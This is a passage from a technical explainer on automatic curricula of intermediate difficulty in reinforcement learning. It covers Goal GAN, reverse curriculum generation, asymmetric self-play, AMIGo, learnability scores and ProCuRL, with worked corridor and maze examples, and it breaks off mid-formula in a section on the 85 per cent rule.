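# Automatic curricula of intermediate difficulty in reinforcement learning

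## Why tasks that are too easy or too hard teach little

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions in an environment such as a maze, a video game or a simulated robot, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses the agent's practice tasks and revises the choice as the agent improves. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, define the field as the family of mechanisms that adapt the distribution of training data to the agent's capabilities. Many of these mechanisms aim at intermediate difficulty, meaning tasks that the agent sometimes solves. The agent in training is called the student, and whatever picks its next task is called the teacher, which can be a sampling rule, a neural network or an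 evolutionary process.

### How the student learns

A policy is the student's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each possible action given what the student observes. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with a discount that gives later rewards less weight.

Rewards can be dense, arriving at many steps and reflecting partial progress, or sparse, arriving rarely. A simple sparse reward is 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 for everything else. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) uses a reward of this kind because it is often easy to check that a robot has reached its target and hard to measure whether it is getting closer. The expected return then equals the success rate p, the probability that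 the current student solves the task.

A value function gives the return that the student can expect from a particular state onwards if it keeps to its current policy. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate this quantity, and they use the estimate as a yardstick when they update the policy. In policy-gradient methods, which include the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the basic update at each step of an episode is

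Δθ ∝ (R − V) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, R for the return from that step on, and V for the critic's estimate. The gradient term is the direction that moves the parameters to make the chosen action more likely, and the bracket sets the sign and size of the move. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) explains that this raises the probability of actions that turned out better than average. Subtracting V makes the update less noisy and keeps it correct on average.

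Suppose a student makes eight attempts at a task and succeeds once, and V is the average return of 1/8. Then R − V is 7/8 for the success and −1/8 for each failure, so the update strongly favours whatever the student did on the successful attempt. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, R equals V and nothing changes. Leaving out V would not help when all eight succeed, because each success would then make the actions taken more likely, and these changes cancel on average. Discounting reduces the problem for easy tasks, because a quick success then has a higher return than a slow one, so a student that always solves a maze can still learn to solve it faster.

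### A corridor of left and right choices

In a corridor with 20 junctions, a student must turn left or right at each one. Only one of the two turns is correct, and the only reward is at the far end. A beginner that chooses at random gets through with probability (1/2)^20, or about once in a million attempts. In 10,000 attempts, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding even once. The same beginner would get through a corridor with 3 junctions about once in 8 attempts.

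The corridor is a textbook problem called the combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states that when success requires H correct choices in a row, a learner that does not adapt its exploration needs on the order of 2^H episodes. Researchers also use such locks as benchmarks. In one version from *Curious Explorer* (2021), random play opens a lock of depth d with probability (1/2)^(d+1). The paper rates depth 5 as "easy" (one success in 64 attempts) and depth 20 as very hard (about one in two million).

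*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, for a similar chain of states, even the exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain as long as the policy gives the correct action a low probability. A small gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is close to the best one or that it seldom reaches the states that matter. According to the analysis in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020), when rewards are sparse, the expected return is flat over much of the space of policy parameters, and gradient steps there amount to a random walk.

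A curriculum avoids this by lengthening the corridor in stages. Once the student reliably makes the first 3 choices, a corridor of 6 leaves it only 3 to guess, so it again succeeds once in 8 attempts. Seven corridors of 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 20 junctions need about 52 attempts in total for a first success in each. Real students need many successes to learn a choice reliably, but even a hundred successes per stage would take only about 5,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that the early choices carry over from one corridor to the next. Florensa and colleagues state the same assumption for their robots, that training on some goals leaves the student able to reach nearby goals at least occasionally.

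A task's difficulty also depends on the student's skill. A student that picks correctly 90 per cent of the time at every junction completes the 20-junction corridor in 12 per cent of attempts, while one that picks correctly 99 per cent of the time completes it in 82 per cent. A fixed list of "medium" tasks would go out of date as the student improves, so the teacher has to keep measuring difficulty during training.

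How much a task's difficulty affects learning depends on the reward. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple model in which the agent outputs one number and earns more the closer it lands to a target. With a dense reward, learning time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, so starting ten times farther away adds only a fixed delay. With a sparse reward, in the simplest version of the model, learning time grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d², where d is the starting distance in effective target widths. Increasing d from 3 to 6 multiplies that expression by about 180,000. They conclude that curricula bring marginal gains under dense rewards and can be necessary for any learning under sparse ones, especially when actions also require effort and the agent can settle for giving up. However,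 their curricula schedule exploration noise and input variability, and their analysis uses averaged updates. The result supports the general direction of the argument but gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a deep network that learns mazes.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* names algorithms built for exploration, such as E³ and RMAX, that can solve the corridor in a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length, at least when there are few enough states to list. Portelas and colleagues describe another approach, hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching the place where the student ended up. Automatic curricula are an alternative to such techniques and can also work alongside them.

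### The loop that the methods share

Nearly all automatic curricula run the same cycle:

1. The teacher proposes a task or a batch of tasks.
2. The student attempts them.
3. A signal, computed from the results, scores each task.
4. The student updates its policy, and the teacher updates its record of scores or its own parameters.

Portelas and colleagues define the teacher's aim as maximising the student's final performance, after a set number of training steps, across all the tasks of interest. Optimising this directly would take too much compute, because judging a single choice of task would mean finishing the training run. The signal in step 3 is a substitute, and most disputes in the field are about which substitute tracks this aim best.

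Automatic curricula differ in where their tasks come from. Florensa and colleagues draw goals from a continuous space, such as the positions in a maze that a four-legged robot should reach, while the maze stays the same. Other systems vary the level, meaning one fully specified environment. A game may build each level from a random seed, a single number that is enough to recreate it. A neural network can also learn to generate levels, or a program can mutate an old level by adding or removing a wall. In unsupervised environment design (UED), designers leave the parameters of an environment open and an algorithm fills them in to make training levels.

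The teacher also needs a signal for choosing among tasks. It can choose tasks whose success rate p lies between two bounds, or score them with a function such as p(1−p). It can also use the recent change in performance, the error in the critic's predictions, or regret, which is the gap between the best attainable return and the student's own. The choice of signal matters because a teacher rewarded for the student's failures, as in training against a worst-case adversary, maximizes its reward by proposing impossible tasks.

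Any signal for choosing levels can be combined with any source of levels. Jiang uses estimates of regret first with randomly drawn levels and then with edited ones. When a new method beats an old one, it is worth checking whether the signal, the source or both changed.

The usual baseline is domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution regardless of the student's ability. Jiang treats it as the special case in which every level gets the same score. It takes little computation and often performs well, and roboticists have used it to prepare simulation-trained policies for the physical world. But the distribution is arbitrary, so the levels most useful to the student may rarely appear.

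Suppose corridor lengths from 1 to 20 are equally likely. A beginner succeeds in about 5 per cent of its episodes, and half of those successes come from the corridor with a single junction. In each of the 13 lengths from 8 upwards, it succeeds at most once in 256 attempts on average. Later, when the student has mastered the first ten junctions, half of all episodes go to corridors it already solves every time, and only lengths 11 to 13 still have something to teach and a success rate of at least one in eight. The student keeps learning because there are always some short corridors, but it wastes most of its practice, and the waste grows with the number of ways in which levels can vary.

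### Origins

People designed curricula by hand long before they automated them. Animal trainers call this shaping, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) cites B. F. Skinner's work on it from 1958. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had named the zone of proximal development, the range of things that a child can do with help but not yet alone. Surveys disagree about the first use in machine learning. Portelas and colleagues credit Selfridge and colleagues, who in 1985 trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, starting with long, light poles and moving to shorter, heavier ones. Narvekar and colleagues date the idea to the early 1990s and Elman's experiments with grammar learning. The idea that a learner might direct its own practice came separately, from research on intrinsic motivation, the tendency to explore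 without external reward. Schmidhuber proposed artificial curiosity in 1991 to help an agent improve its model of the world, and in 2007 Oudeyer and colleagues, working on robots that develop as children do, proposed using learning progress to guide practice. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) divides this research into knowledge-based motivation, which rewards an agent according to how its experience compares with its predictions, and competence-based motivation, which rewards it for achieving goals that it sets itself.

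### Six test mazes

We can compare the signals on the same six hypothetical mazes, with numbers made up for illustration. In every maze, the student earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the exit within the time limit and 0 otherwise. Each maze has the student's current success rate p and a best attainable rate b, which is the success rate of the best possible policy.

| Maze | p | b | Situation |
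|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | The student reaches the exit every time. |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | A wall seals off the exit. |
| Half-learned | 0.5 | 1 | The student still guesses at one fork, though visible cues mark the right branch. |
| Solvable but not yet solved | 0 | 1 | A route exists, but the student never completes it. |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | Hidden chance places the exit behind one of two doors, and the student may open only one. |
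| Slipping | 0.3 | 1 | The student once solved the maze every time and has since lost much of the skill. |

For the solvable but unsolved maze, p = 0 means a success rate too small to show up in any practical number of attempts, as with the beginner in the long corridor. The teacher can estimate p by counting successes, but it cannot observe b. Success counts alone do not distinguish the half-learned maze from the coin-flip maze, or the impossible maze from the unsolved one. The teacher needs a record of earlier results to recognise the slipping maze. Florensa and colleagues explicitly assume that if a goal is reachable, some policy reaches it reliably, and the coin-flip maze violates this assumption.

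## Goal generators: keeping the success rate between two bounds

A teacher can hold tasks at intermediate difficulty by setting a lower and an upper bound on the success rate and training only on what falls between them. Florensa and colleagues applied this rule to robots that must learn to reach many positions. They call the tasks between the bounds goals of intermediate difficulty, and define the set for the policy π_i, the student after i rounds of training, as

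GOID_i = {g : R_min ≤ R^g(π_i) ≤ R_max}

where R^g(π_i) is the student's success rate on goal g. In all their experiments R_min was 0.1 and R_max was 0.9. The bounds leave out goals that the student hardly ever reaches and goals that it has already mastered. One network learns all the goals, because the policy receives the current goal as an extra input. The researchers judge it by coverage, its average success rate over all the goals in the test.

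The teacher still needs a way to find goals that meet this definition. Goal GAN, the method Florensa and colleagues propose, trains a neural network to produce them directly. In a continuous space, the teacher could instead draw goals at random, have the student try each one several times and discard those outside the bounds, but most of the effort would go into measuring success rates.

### How Goal GAN works

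A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator scores how closely each sample resembles the real data. In Goal GAN, a sample is a goal, such as a pair of coordinates in a maze, and the "real data" are goals that recently proved to be of intermediate difficulty. Training runs as follows:

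1. Before training, the untrained student moves around, and the generator learns to imitate the positions it happens to visit. Goals drawn from the whole space would nearly all be out of reach.
2. The generator proposes 200 goals, with some random noise added, and the teacher draws another 100 from a buffer of earlier goals.
3. The student practises on these goals for five policy updates of 100 episodes each.
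4. The teacher computes the fraction of successes for each goal from those same episodes. The goal gets the label y = 1 if the fraction lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and y = 0 otherwise.
5. The discriminator and the generator train on the labelled goals for 200 alternating steps.
6. The teacher adds new goals to the buffer if they are far enough from the ones already there, and the cycle returns to step 2.

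The buffer protects old skills. A mastered goal leaves the window, so a student that practised only inside the window could forget it.

In step 5, the discriminator D and the generator G minimise these two losses:

D: E_g[ y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + E_z[ (D(G(z)) + 1)² ]

G: E_z[ D(G(z))² ]

Here z is the generator's random input. The discriminator's loss has three terms. The first pushes its score towards 1 for goals labelled intermediate, the second towards −1 for goals labelled too easy or too hard, and the third towards −1 for goals the generator has just produced. An ordinary least-squares GAN has no second term. Florensa and colleagues added it because intermediate goals are scarce and the rejected ones also indicate which goals to avoid.

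The generator is trained to bring its score to 0, for a reason that follows from the discriminator's loss. Suppose a goal appears among the labelled goals with density u as a good example and v as a bad one, and the generator produces it with density w. The score that minimises the loss is then (u − v − w)/(u + v + w). This equals 0 when the goal has no bad labels and the generator produces it exactly as often as it appears as a good example. The score is negative where the generator produces goals too often or bad labels accumulate, and positive where it produces good goals too rarely.

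### Ants, mazes and extra dimensions

The main experiments used the ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight controllable joints and a state of 41 numbers. It had to get within half a metre of a goal point in at most 500 steps. The goal could be anywhere in an open square of 10 by 10 metres in one task, and anywhere in a U-shaped maze in the other. Florensa and colleagues report the results as learning curves averaged over ten runs, which show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps between them.

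Goal GAN learned fastest in both settings. Drawing goals uniformly did very poorly, since most episodes had goals that the ant could not yet reach or that lay outside the maze. When the researchers replaced the sparse reward with a penalty for distance from the goal, the ant learned to stay still. Two earlier curriculum methods, asymmetric self-play (described below) and SAGG-RIAC, which follows learning progress, did better than these baselines but worse than Goal GAN. The learning curves make self-play look more efficient than it was, because they leave out the episodes used to train its goal-setting policy, which at least double the number it needs.

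These comparisons change both the signal and the source of goals. To test the window more directly, the researchers kept the generator but ignored the labels, so the GAN imitated every goal attempted in the previous round. Practice still spread outwards because of the added noise, but the student learned more slowly. They also tried drawing goals at random and keeping only those inside the window, which required orders of magnitude more labelling. This did only slightly better than Goal GAN, even though only about 20 per cent of Goal GAN's practice goals were of intermediate difficulty at any time. In these tasks, a student seems able to make good progress when only a modest share of its goals are suitable. Selecting goals by learning progress rather than the window produced very similar curves, though learning progress took more attempts to measure.

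In a maze with several branching paths, suitable goals lie in several places at once. For this maze, the researchers replaced the ant with a simple point mass, and the generator produced goals along all the branches. Coverage rose from 1.4 per cent after the first iteration to 53 per cent after 10, 78 per cent after 30 and 98 per cent after 100.

The last experiment added dimensions to the goal space while leaving the point mass only a thin region to move in. This region fills 20 per cent of the space in two dimensions and, calculated from the measurements given, about 3 parts in a million in six (the paper prints 0.00023). As dimensions were added, performance fell quickly with uniform sampling and much less with Goal GAN. The experiment is evidence that the generator can find a small feasible region. But the task did not need a curriculum: a plain distance reward scored perfectly, since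 the best route was a straight line.

### The window on the six mazes

With exact success rates, the window from 0.1 to 0.9 admits three of the six test mazes: the half-learned one (p = 0.5), the slipping one (0.3) and the coin-flip one (0.5). It rejects the mastered maze as too easy and the impossible and unsolved mazes as too hard.

Rejecting the unsolved maze is reasonable for now because practising on it would produce no reward. But the teacher does not choose other mazes to prepare the student for it. The student has to learn to solve it occasionally by practising on other mazes, and Florensa and colleagues assume that this kind of transfer happens between neighbouring goals. The window correctly includes the slipping maze while p stays above 0.1. If the student forgot it completely, it would fall outside the window, and only the buffer of old goals could bring it back.

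The teacher does not know p, and in practice it estimates p from very few attempts. Three hundred goals share 500 episodes, fewer than two each on average, and Florensa and colleagues state that most labels rest on at most four attempts. With so few, a goal looks intermediate exactly when the student has both succeeded and failed at it. For n attempts, up to ten, this happens with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

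The table gives the chance that a goal receives the intermediate label. With four attempts and a true success rate of 0.05, this chance is 1 − 0.05⁴ − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent.

| True success rate | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 18.5% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 75% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87.5% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 18.5% | 14% |

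Such errors add up when hard goals are common. Suppose 80 of 100 goals have a true success rate of 0.05 and the other 20 have a rate of 0.5. After four attempts at each goal, about 15 of the hard goals and 17 or 18 of the suitable ones are labelled intermediate, so nearly half of the GAN's positive examples are wrong. More attempts help mainly with goals whose true rates are far from the bounds. A goal with a true rate of 0.05 still has a 14 per cent chance of being mislabelled after 40 attempts.

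Most of these mistakes are mild. A goal that the student reaches once in 20 attempts may soon be a suitable one, and an impossible goal never gets a positive label, because it never produces a success. The method also seems insensitive to its settings. Florensa and colleagues report that any R_min between 0 and 0.25 and any R_max between 0.75 and 1 would give almost the same result. This is because four attempts cannot produce a success rate strictly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. They also tried "true" labels based on three fresh attempts by the updated policy, which improved learning only slightly. This shows that labels one round out of date do little harm, but it does not measure the effect of noise, because three attempts are as noisy as four.

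### Goals that no policy reaches reliably

The coin-flip maze causes a lasting error that better measurement cannot fix. A goal that the student has learned can leave the window only if its success rate rises above R_max. The best possible rate in the maze is 0.5, so the maze stays in the window even after the student has learned it. The method of Florensa and colleagues therefore depends on their assumption that goals can be reached reliably, which they consider reasonable for any practical robotics problem.

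The coin-flip maze's share of the practice also grows. At first the teacher divides practice among three mazes. Once the student has mastered the half-learned maze and the slipping maze, only the coin-flip maze still has a positive label, so the generator mostly proposes that one. The student learns nothing from it because the expected return is 0.5 whichever door the student opens. R − V is +0.5 or −0.5 by luck, and the updates change the policy at random. Drawing a third of the goals from the buffer would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

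Less extreme cases have the same problem. If a slippery floor caps the success rate for some goal at 0.85, that goal never leaves a window that ends at 0.9. Lowering R_max to 0.8 would remove it, but the student would then stop practising every ordinary goal once it reached 80 per cent success. To separate the two kinds of goal, the teacher needs either an estimate of the best attainable rate or a measure of whether the student's rate is still changing.

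### Starting near the goal and moving back

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) keeps the goal fixed and varies the starting point, the opposite of Goal GAN. This suits tasks in which only one goal matters, such as turning a key in a lock. The student first practises right next to the goal, then from starts farther and farther away. In the corridor of 20 junctions, it would start three junctions before the exit and move back another three each time it had learned the last stretch.

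Narvekar and colleagues describe an earlier version in which the designers defined a step back from the goal by how large the goal looked in the robot's camera image, with a larger image meaning a closer state. Reverse curriculum generation replaces such hand-made measures with random movement. The algorithm places the robot at a known start, applies 50 random actions and collects the states it passes through. It repeats this until it has 10,000 states, keeps 200 of them and adds 100 earlier starts. After training, it keeps the starts with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 and begins the next random walks from them. Random actions work better here than random changes to the robot's position, because a small change to the joint angles can put the arm inside a solid object.

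The method needs a simulator that can place the robot in any state, one example of a state in which the task is complete, and a system in which random actions can eventually lead from the goal to every relevant start and back. The last condition rules out tasks with major irreversible steps, such as passing through a one-way door in a maze.

Florensa and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with a simulated seven-joint arm. The arm had to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg, and to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. With training from uniformly drawn starts, success rates reached only about 10 per cent for the ring and 2 per cent for the key, because the arm succeeded only when the task was almost complete at the start. With the reverse curriculum, it succeeded from a wide range of distant starts. Random walks from all previous starts, without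 the window, also beat uniform training but learned more slowly, so the backward expansion and the window each contributed. The test favours the method in one respect, because the researchers could not sample feasible arm positions directly and instead collected the test starts by long random walks from the goal. The results therefore include few positions that random movement rarely reaches.

Later work addresses this dependence on random movement. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) argues that random backward steps are likely to miss states that are hard to reach by chance, so its method steps back along a demonstrated solution instead. *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) points out that the start states in a round can be unbalanced, which makes the policy overfit or slows the expansion.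 Its method trains several students at once and periodically swaps critics among them.

### Asymmetric self-play

A second policy can also find goals by acting in the environment itself. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, call this policy Alice and the student Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. Bob must either undo what Alice did and return to the starting state, or, if the environment can be reset, start from the same state and reach the one in which Alice stopped. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

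R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −γ t_B

where γ is a scaling factor. When Bob fails, t_B counts as all the time left in the episode.

Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps. If Alice walks 5 steps and Bob returns in 5, Alice receives no reward. If Bob fails, t_B is the remaining 25 steps and Alice receives 20γ. If Alice walks 12 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 18 and she receives only 6γ. Alice's reward is therefore highest for the shortest task that Bob cannot do. The method sets no bounds on the success rate, and every goal is known to be reachable because Alice has just reached it.

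Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that if neither policy can improve against the other, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. Otherwise Alice could earn a reward by proposing a pair of states on which Bob is slow. The argument assumes a finite number of states, policies stored as tables with a separate entry for each situation, deterministic moves, and an environment that can be perfectly reversed or reset. It doesn't hold when moves are random, because Bob can fail through bad luck at a task Alice completed by chance, and Alice then collects a reward that no improvement in Bob can remove.

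In practice Alice tends to settle on a narrow set of tasks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw this with a simulated swimming worm, where Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction. They attribute it to Alice's objective, which rewards finding the single hardest task and does not reward variety. In the point-mass maze from the reverse-curriculum experiments, Florensa and colleagues found that a student trained by self-play never learned to reach the goal from more than 40 per cent of the starts. They explain that if Bob improves faster than Alice, he beats her time on every task she knows, so all her rewards become zero and she has nothing to learn from. They demonstrated this with an artificial Bob whose range they suddenly enlarged. Sukhbaatar and colleagues objected that such jumps are unlikely in real training. This objection weakens the explanation but does not account for the failure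 in the maze, where Bob learned normally. The two groups' results may differ partly because Florensa and colleagues gave Alice a continuous policy that favours one direction at a time, while the original experiments used discrete actions.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that self-play sped up learning on a StarCraft task in which the agent gathers minerals and builds soldiers. Self-play also reached higher final performance than a method that rewards visits to rarely seen states. However, they counted only the episodes of the target task, not the self-play episodes.

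*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), a later version from OpenAI, trains Bob to imitate Alice's trajectory whenever he fails to reach the goal. It leaves out the goals Bob did reach, because Alice may have reached them by accident and by a poor route. This changes the argument for intermediate difficulty, because Bob can now learn from Alice's solution even when his own success rate on a goal is 0. Alice may still propose goals that are too complex. According to *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024), designers can prevent this by adding a hand-written penalty for undesirable goals.

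### AMIGo: counting steps

*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) replaces the acting Alice with a network that takes the initial state of a level as input and outputs a goal. The experiments use MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, where the layout changes in every episode. Each goal is a tile, and the student reaches it by changing what is on the tile, for example by stepping onto it or opening the door there. Goal GAN does not transfer easily to this setting, because its generator does not take the current layout as input and a goal from its buffer may lie inside a wall in the next episode.

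In AMIGo, the teacher receives a reward of α = 0.7 if the student takes at least t* steps to reach the goal, and a penalty of β = 0.3 if the student reaches it sooner or not at all. The threshold t* rises by one each time the student reaches ten goals in a row that each take more than t* steps, so the teacher has to propose goals that take longer to reach.

Under this rule, "intermediate" has a different meaning, because the teacher does best with goals that the student always reaches but only after a long time. If q is the probability that the student reaches the goal slowly enough, the teacher's expected reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3, which is highest when q = 1. Among the six mazes, the impossible maze and the unsolved one would each give the teacher −0.3 per attempt, and the coin-flip maze would give at most 0.2 on average. A mastered maze would give 0.7 as long as the student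 still needed t* steps. The rule therefore has some protection against coin flips that the window lacks, though it depends on the number of steps being a fair measure of difficulty.

Campero and colleagues compared AMIGo with other exploration methods on six MiniGrid tasks, using five runs each. The reward is close to 1 for a quick solution and 0 for failure. On the three medium tasks, AMIGo scored 0.93, 0.92 and 0.83, about the same as the best alternatives. On the three hard tasks, it averaged 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17, while the next best method, which rewards visits to unfamiliar states, averaged 0.23, 0 and 0. Results varied widely between runs. The 0.17 average has a standard deviation of 0.34, which would result if one run had learned the task and the other four had scored 0. Asymmetric self-play scored 0 on all six tasks, both in its reversible form and with the original code. *Improving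 Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) later extended AMIGo's teacher to goals stated in words.

### What replaced the GAN

These results date from 2017 to 2021 and come from small networks trained on simulated robots and grid worlds. In the Goal GAN experiments, for example, the ant's policy had two hidden layers of 32 units. Researchers have since continued to choose goals by difficulty but found simpler ways to generate those goals.

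Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, kept the bounds on the success rate but did not use a generator to propose goals. When the student reaches a goal, it keeps acting at random for a fixed number of steps. If that goal was of intermediate difficulty, the places the student passes become candidates for new goals. The reverse curriculum uses similar random walks, but this method does not need to reset the simulator to arbitrary states. It performed about as well as Goal GAN on both ant tasks. The extra steps take time, but every candidate is a place the student has visited, whereas a GAN can propose points inside a wall.

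Colas and colleagues define a goal as a description and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The Goal GAN experiments used straight-line distance for this measurement, which is misleading when a wall separates two nearby points. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate how many actions it takes to get from one state to another, and the student did about as well with this estimate as with the hand-chosen distance.

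*Automatic Goal Generation Using Dynamical Distance Learning* (Prakash, Mohsenin and colleagues, 2021) also chooses goals without bounds on the success rate. Its teacher takes a random batch of states that the student has already visited, predicts how many steps each is from the start, and picks a goal from the most distant group. As the student improves, it travels farther, so the goals move outwards too. On three robot-arm tasks and one ant task, the student learned faster than with random goals, although the final success rates were mostly the same. Both conditions used hindsight experience replay. The paper does not compare the method with Goal GAN, so the experiments do not show whether distance is a better signal than success rate. Visited states are at least reachable, but the student may have reached the most distant ones only once, by accident.

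Another method, which Campero and colleagues attribute to Zhang and colleagues (2020), trains several value functions and uses their disagreement to identify goals of intermediate difficulty. It avoids the GAN but requires training several networks. More recently, language models have begun to write their own practice problems, and researchers again filter these by whether the success rate falls between two bounds.

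## Learnability and learning progress: which tasks promise the most improvement

A window of success rates from 0.1 to 0.9 treats a task with a rate of 0.15 and one with a rate of 0.5 as equally good. A teacher can instead rank tasks by how much the student is likely to gain from each. One measure is learnability, p(1−p), where p is the student's success rate on the task. It is 0 for tasks the student always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Sampling for Learnability, a later method for choosing levels, uses this measure directly. Another measure is learning progress, the recent change in the student's performance on a task.

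### Three derivations of p(1−p)

The simplest argument is that a student with a sparse reward learns mainly from its successes, which occur with probability p. Its success rate can rise by at most 1−p. A task is therefore worth practising if both the chance of success and the room for improvement are large, as measured by their product, p(1−p).

The same expression is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. In the policy-gradient update, R − V sets the size of each step. If the critic correctly predicts V = p, then R − V is 1−p after a success and −p after a failure, and its average square is

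p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

Tasks that the student solves half the time therefore produce the largest updates. Large updates are not always useful, though, and in the coin-flip maze they are pure noise. The formula also applies only to outcomes of 0 or 1. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on training language models with open-ended tasks, notes that when scores can also fall between 0 and 1, with an average of μ, μ(1−μ) is only an upper limit on the variance. For example, if a student scores exactly 0.5 every time, the variance is zero, but the formula gives 0.25.

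A third derivation starts from the policy. Suppose a task requires one decision and the student makes it correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the logistic function of a parameter θ. The slope of this function is dp/dθ = p(1−p), so raising θ by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to a success rate of 50 per cent but only about half a point to a rate of 5 per cent.

The best success rate is lower when a task requires several decisions. If a corridor has k junctions, each with its own parameter and the same probability of a correct turn, the gradient of the success rate p is largest at p = (k/(k+1))^k, which is 0.5 for one junction, 0.42 for three and 0.38 for 20.

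### ProCuRL and the best attainable rate

Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derived a more general rule, ProCuRL, from two simplified students. The teacher picks the task with the highest value of

p(b − p)

where b is the best attainable success rate, as in the six test mazes. If every task can be solved reliably, b = 1 and the rule reduces to learnability.

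In the first model, each task is a single choice between two actions. One action succeeds with probability b and the other always fails. If the student picks the better action with probability π, its success rate is p = bπ. After a success, the update moves the student's two parameters towards their ideal values by a total of 2η(1−π), where η is the learning rate. After a failure, the reward is 0 and nothing moves. The expected progress is therefore

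2η · bπ(1−π) = 2ηp(1 − p/b)

This equals p(b−p) multiplied by 2η/b, so the two formulas can rank tasks differently when b varies. Both give 0 when the student has reached the best attainable rate.

The second model treats the success rates themselves as what the student learns, without modeling the policy. After a success, the student closes a fraction α of the gap between p and b, and after a failure it closes a smaller fraction β. Its expected gain is (b−p)(αp + β(1−p)), which becomes p(b−p) when α = 1 and β = 0. The preference for intermediate tasks depends on how much less the student learns from failure than from success. With b = 1, if the student learns a quarter as much from a failure as from a success, the best success rate is 1/3. If it learns at least half as much, the best task is one that it never solves. A small β is plausible for sparse rewards, but a student that relabels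 its failures or imitates Alice's solutions may benefit from harder tasks.

Both derivations assume that practice on one task doesn't affect any other. They include the immediate gain on the chosen task but do not include how practice on it prepares the student for a harder one, which was the reason for lengthening the corridor in stages. Tzannetos and colleagues leave related tasks to future work.

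The general rule correctly gives the coin-flip maze a score of 0, because p = b = 0.5. The half-learned maze scores 0.25 and the slipping maze 0.21. But the teacher cannot observe b, and Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1 for every task in their experiments, which would give the coin-flip maze the maximum score. They acknowledge that this choice can fail when all the best attainable rates are below 0.5, and suggest estimating b from the student's best attempts. That would not help with the coin-flip maze, because the best attempts at it are all successes.

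One version of ProCuRL measures p with extra attempts, while another saves computation by using the critic's prediction instead. Both choose tasks at random, but tasks with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. The table shows the average reward, from 0 to 1, on the training tasks after one million training steps. In the point-mass task, the student steers through a gate, and in the Karel task, it uses simple commands to turn one grid into another.

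| How the teacher chooses tasks | Point mass | Karel |
|---|---|---|
| p(1−p), measured with extra attempts | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| p(1−p), from the critic | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Prioritized level replay | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Uniformly at random | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Prefers high p | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Prefers low p | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Neither factor of the product works well alone on both tasks. The best results required measuring p, which brought the total to 17 million steps for the point mass and 34 million for Karel. The version that uses the critic needed no extra steps, but it did about as well as prioritized level replay, which chooses levels by prediction error. On the point mass, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for these two methods are ±0.18 and ±0.13, far wider than the difference between their results.

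### Why another analysis arrives at 85 per cent

*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) puts the best success rate much higher. Its learner sorts stimuli into two classes, for example by judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Each stimulus has a strength Δ, such as the share of dots that move together. The learner perceives this strength with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/β, so β measures the learner's precision. It answers correctly with probability F(βΔ), where F is the cumulative normal distribution.

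Learning raises β by gradient descent on the error rate. A small increase in β raises accuracy in proportion to

Δ · f(βΔ)

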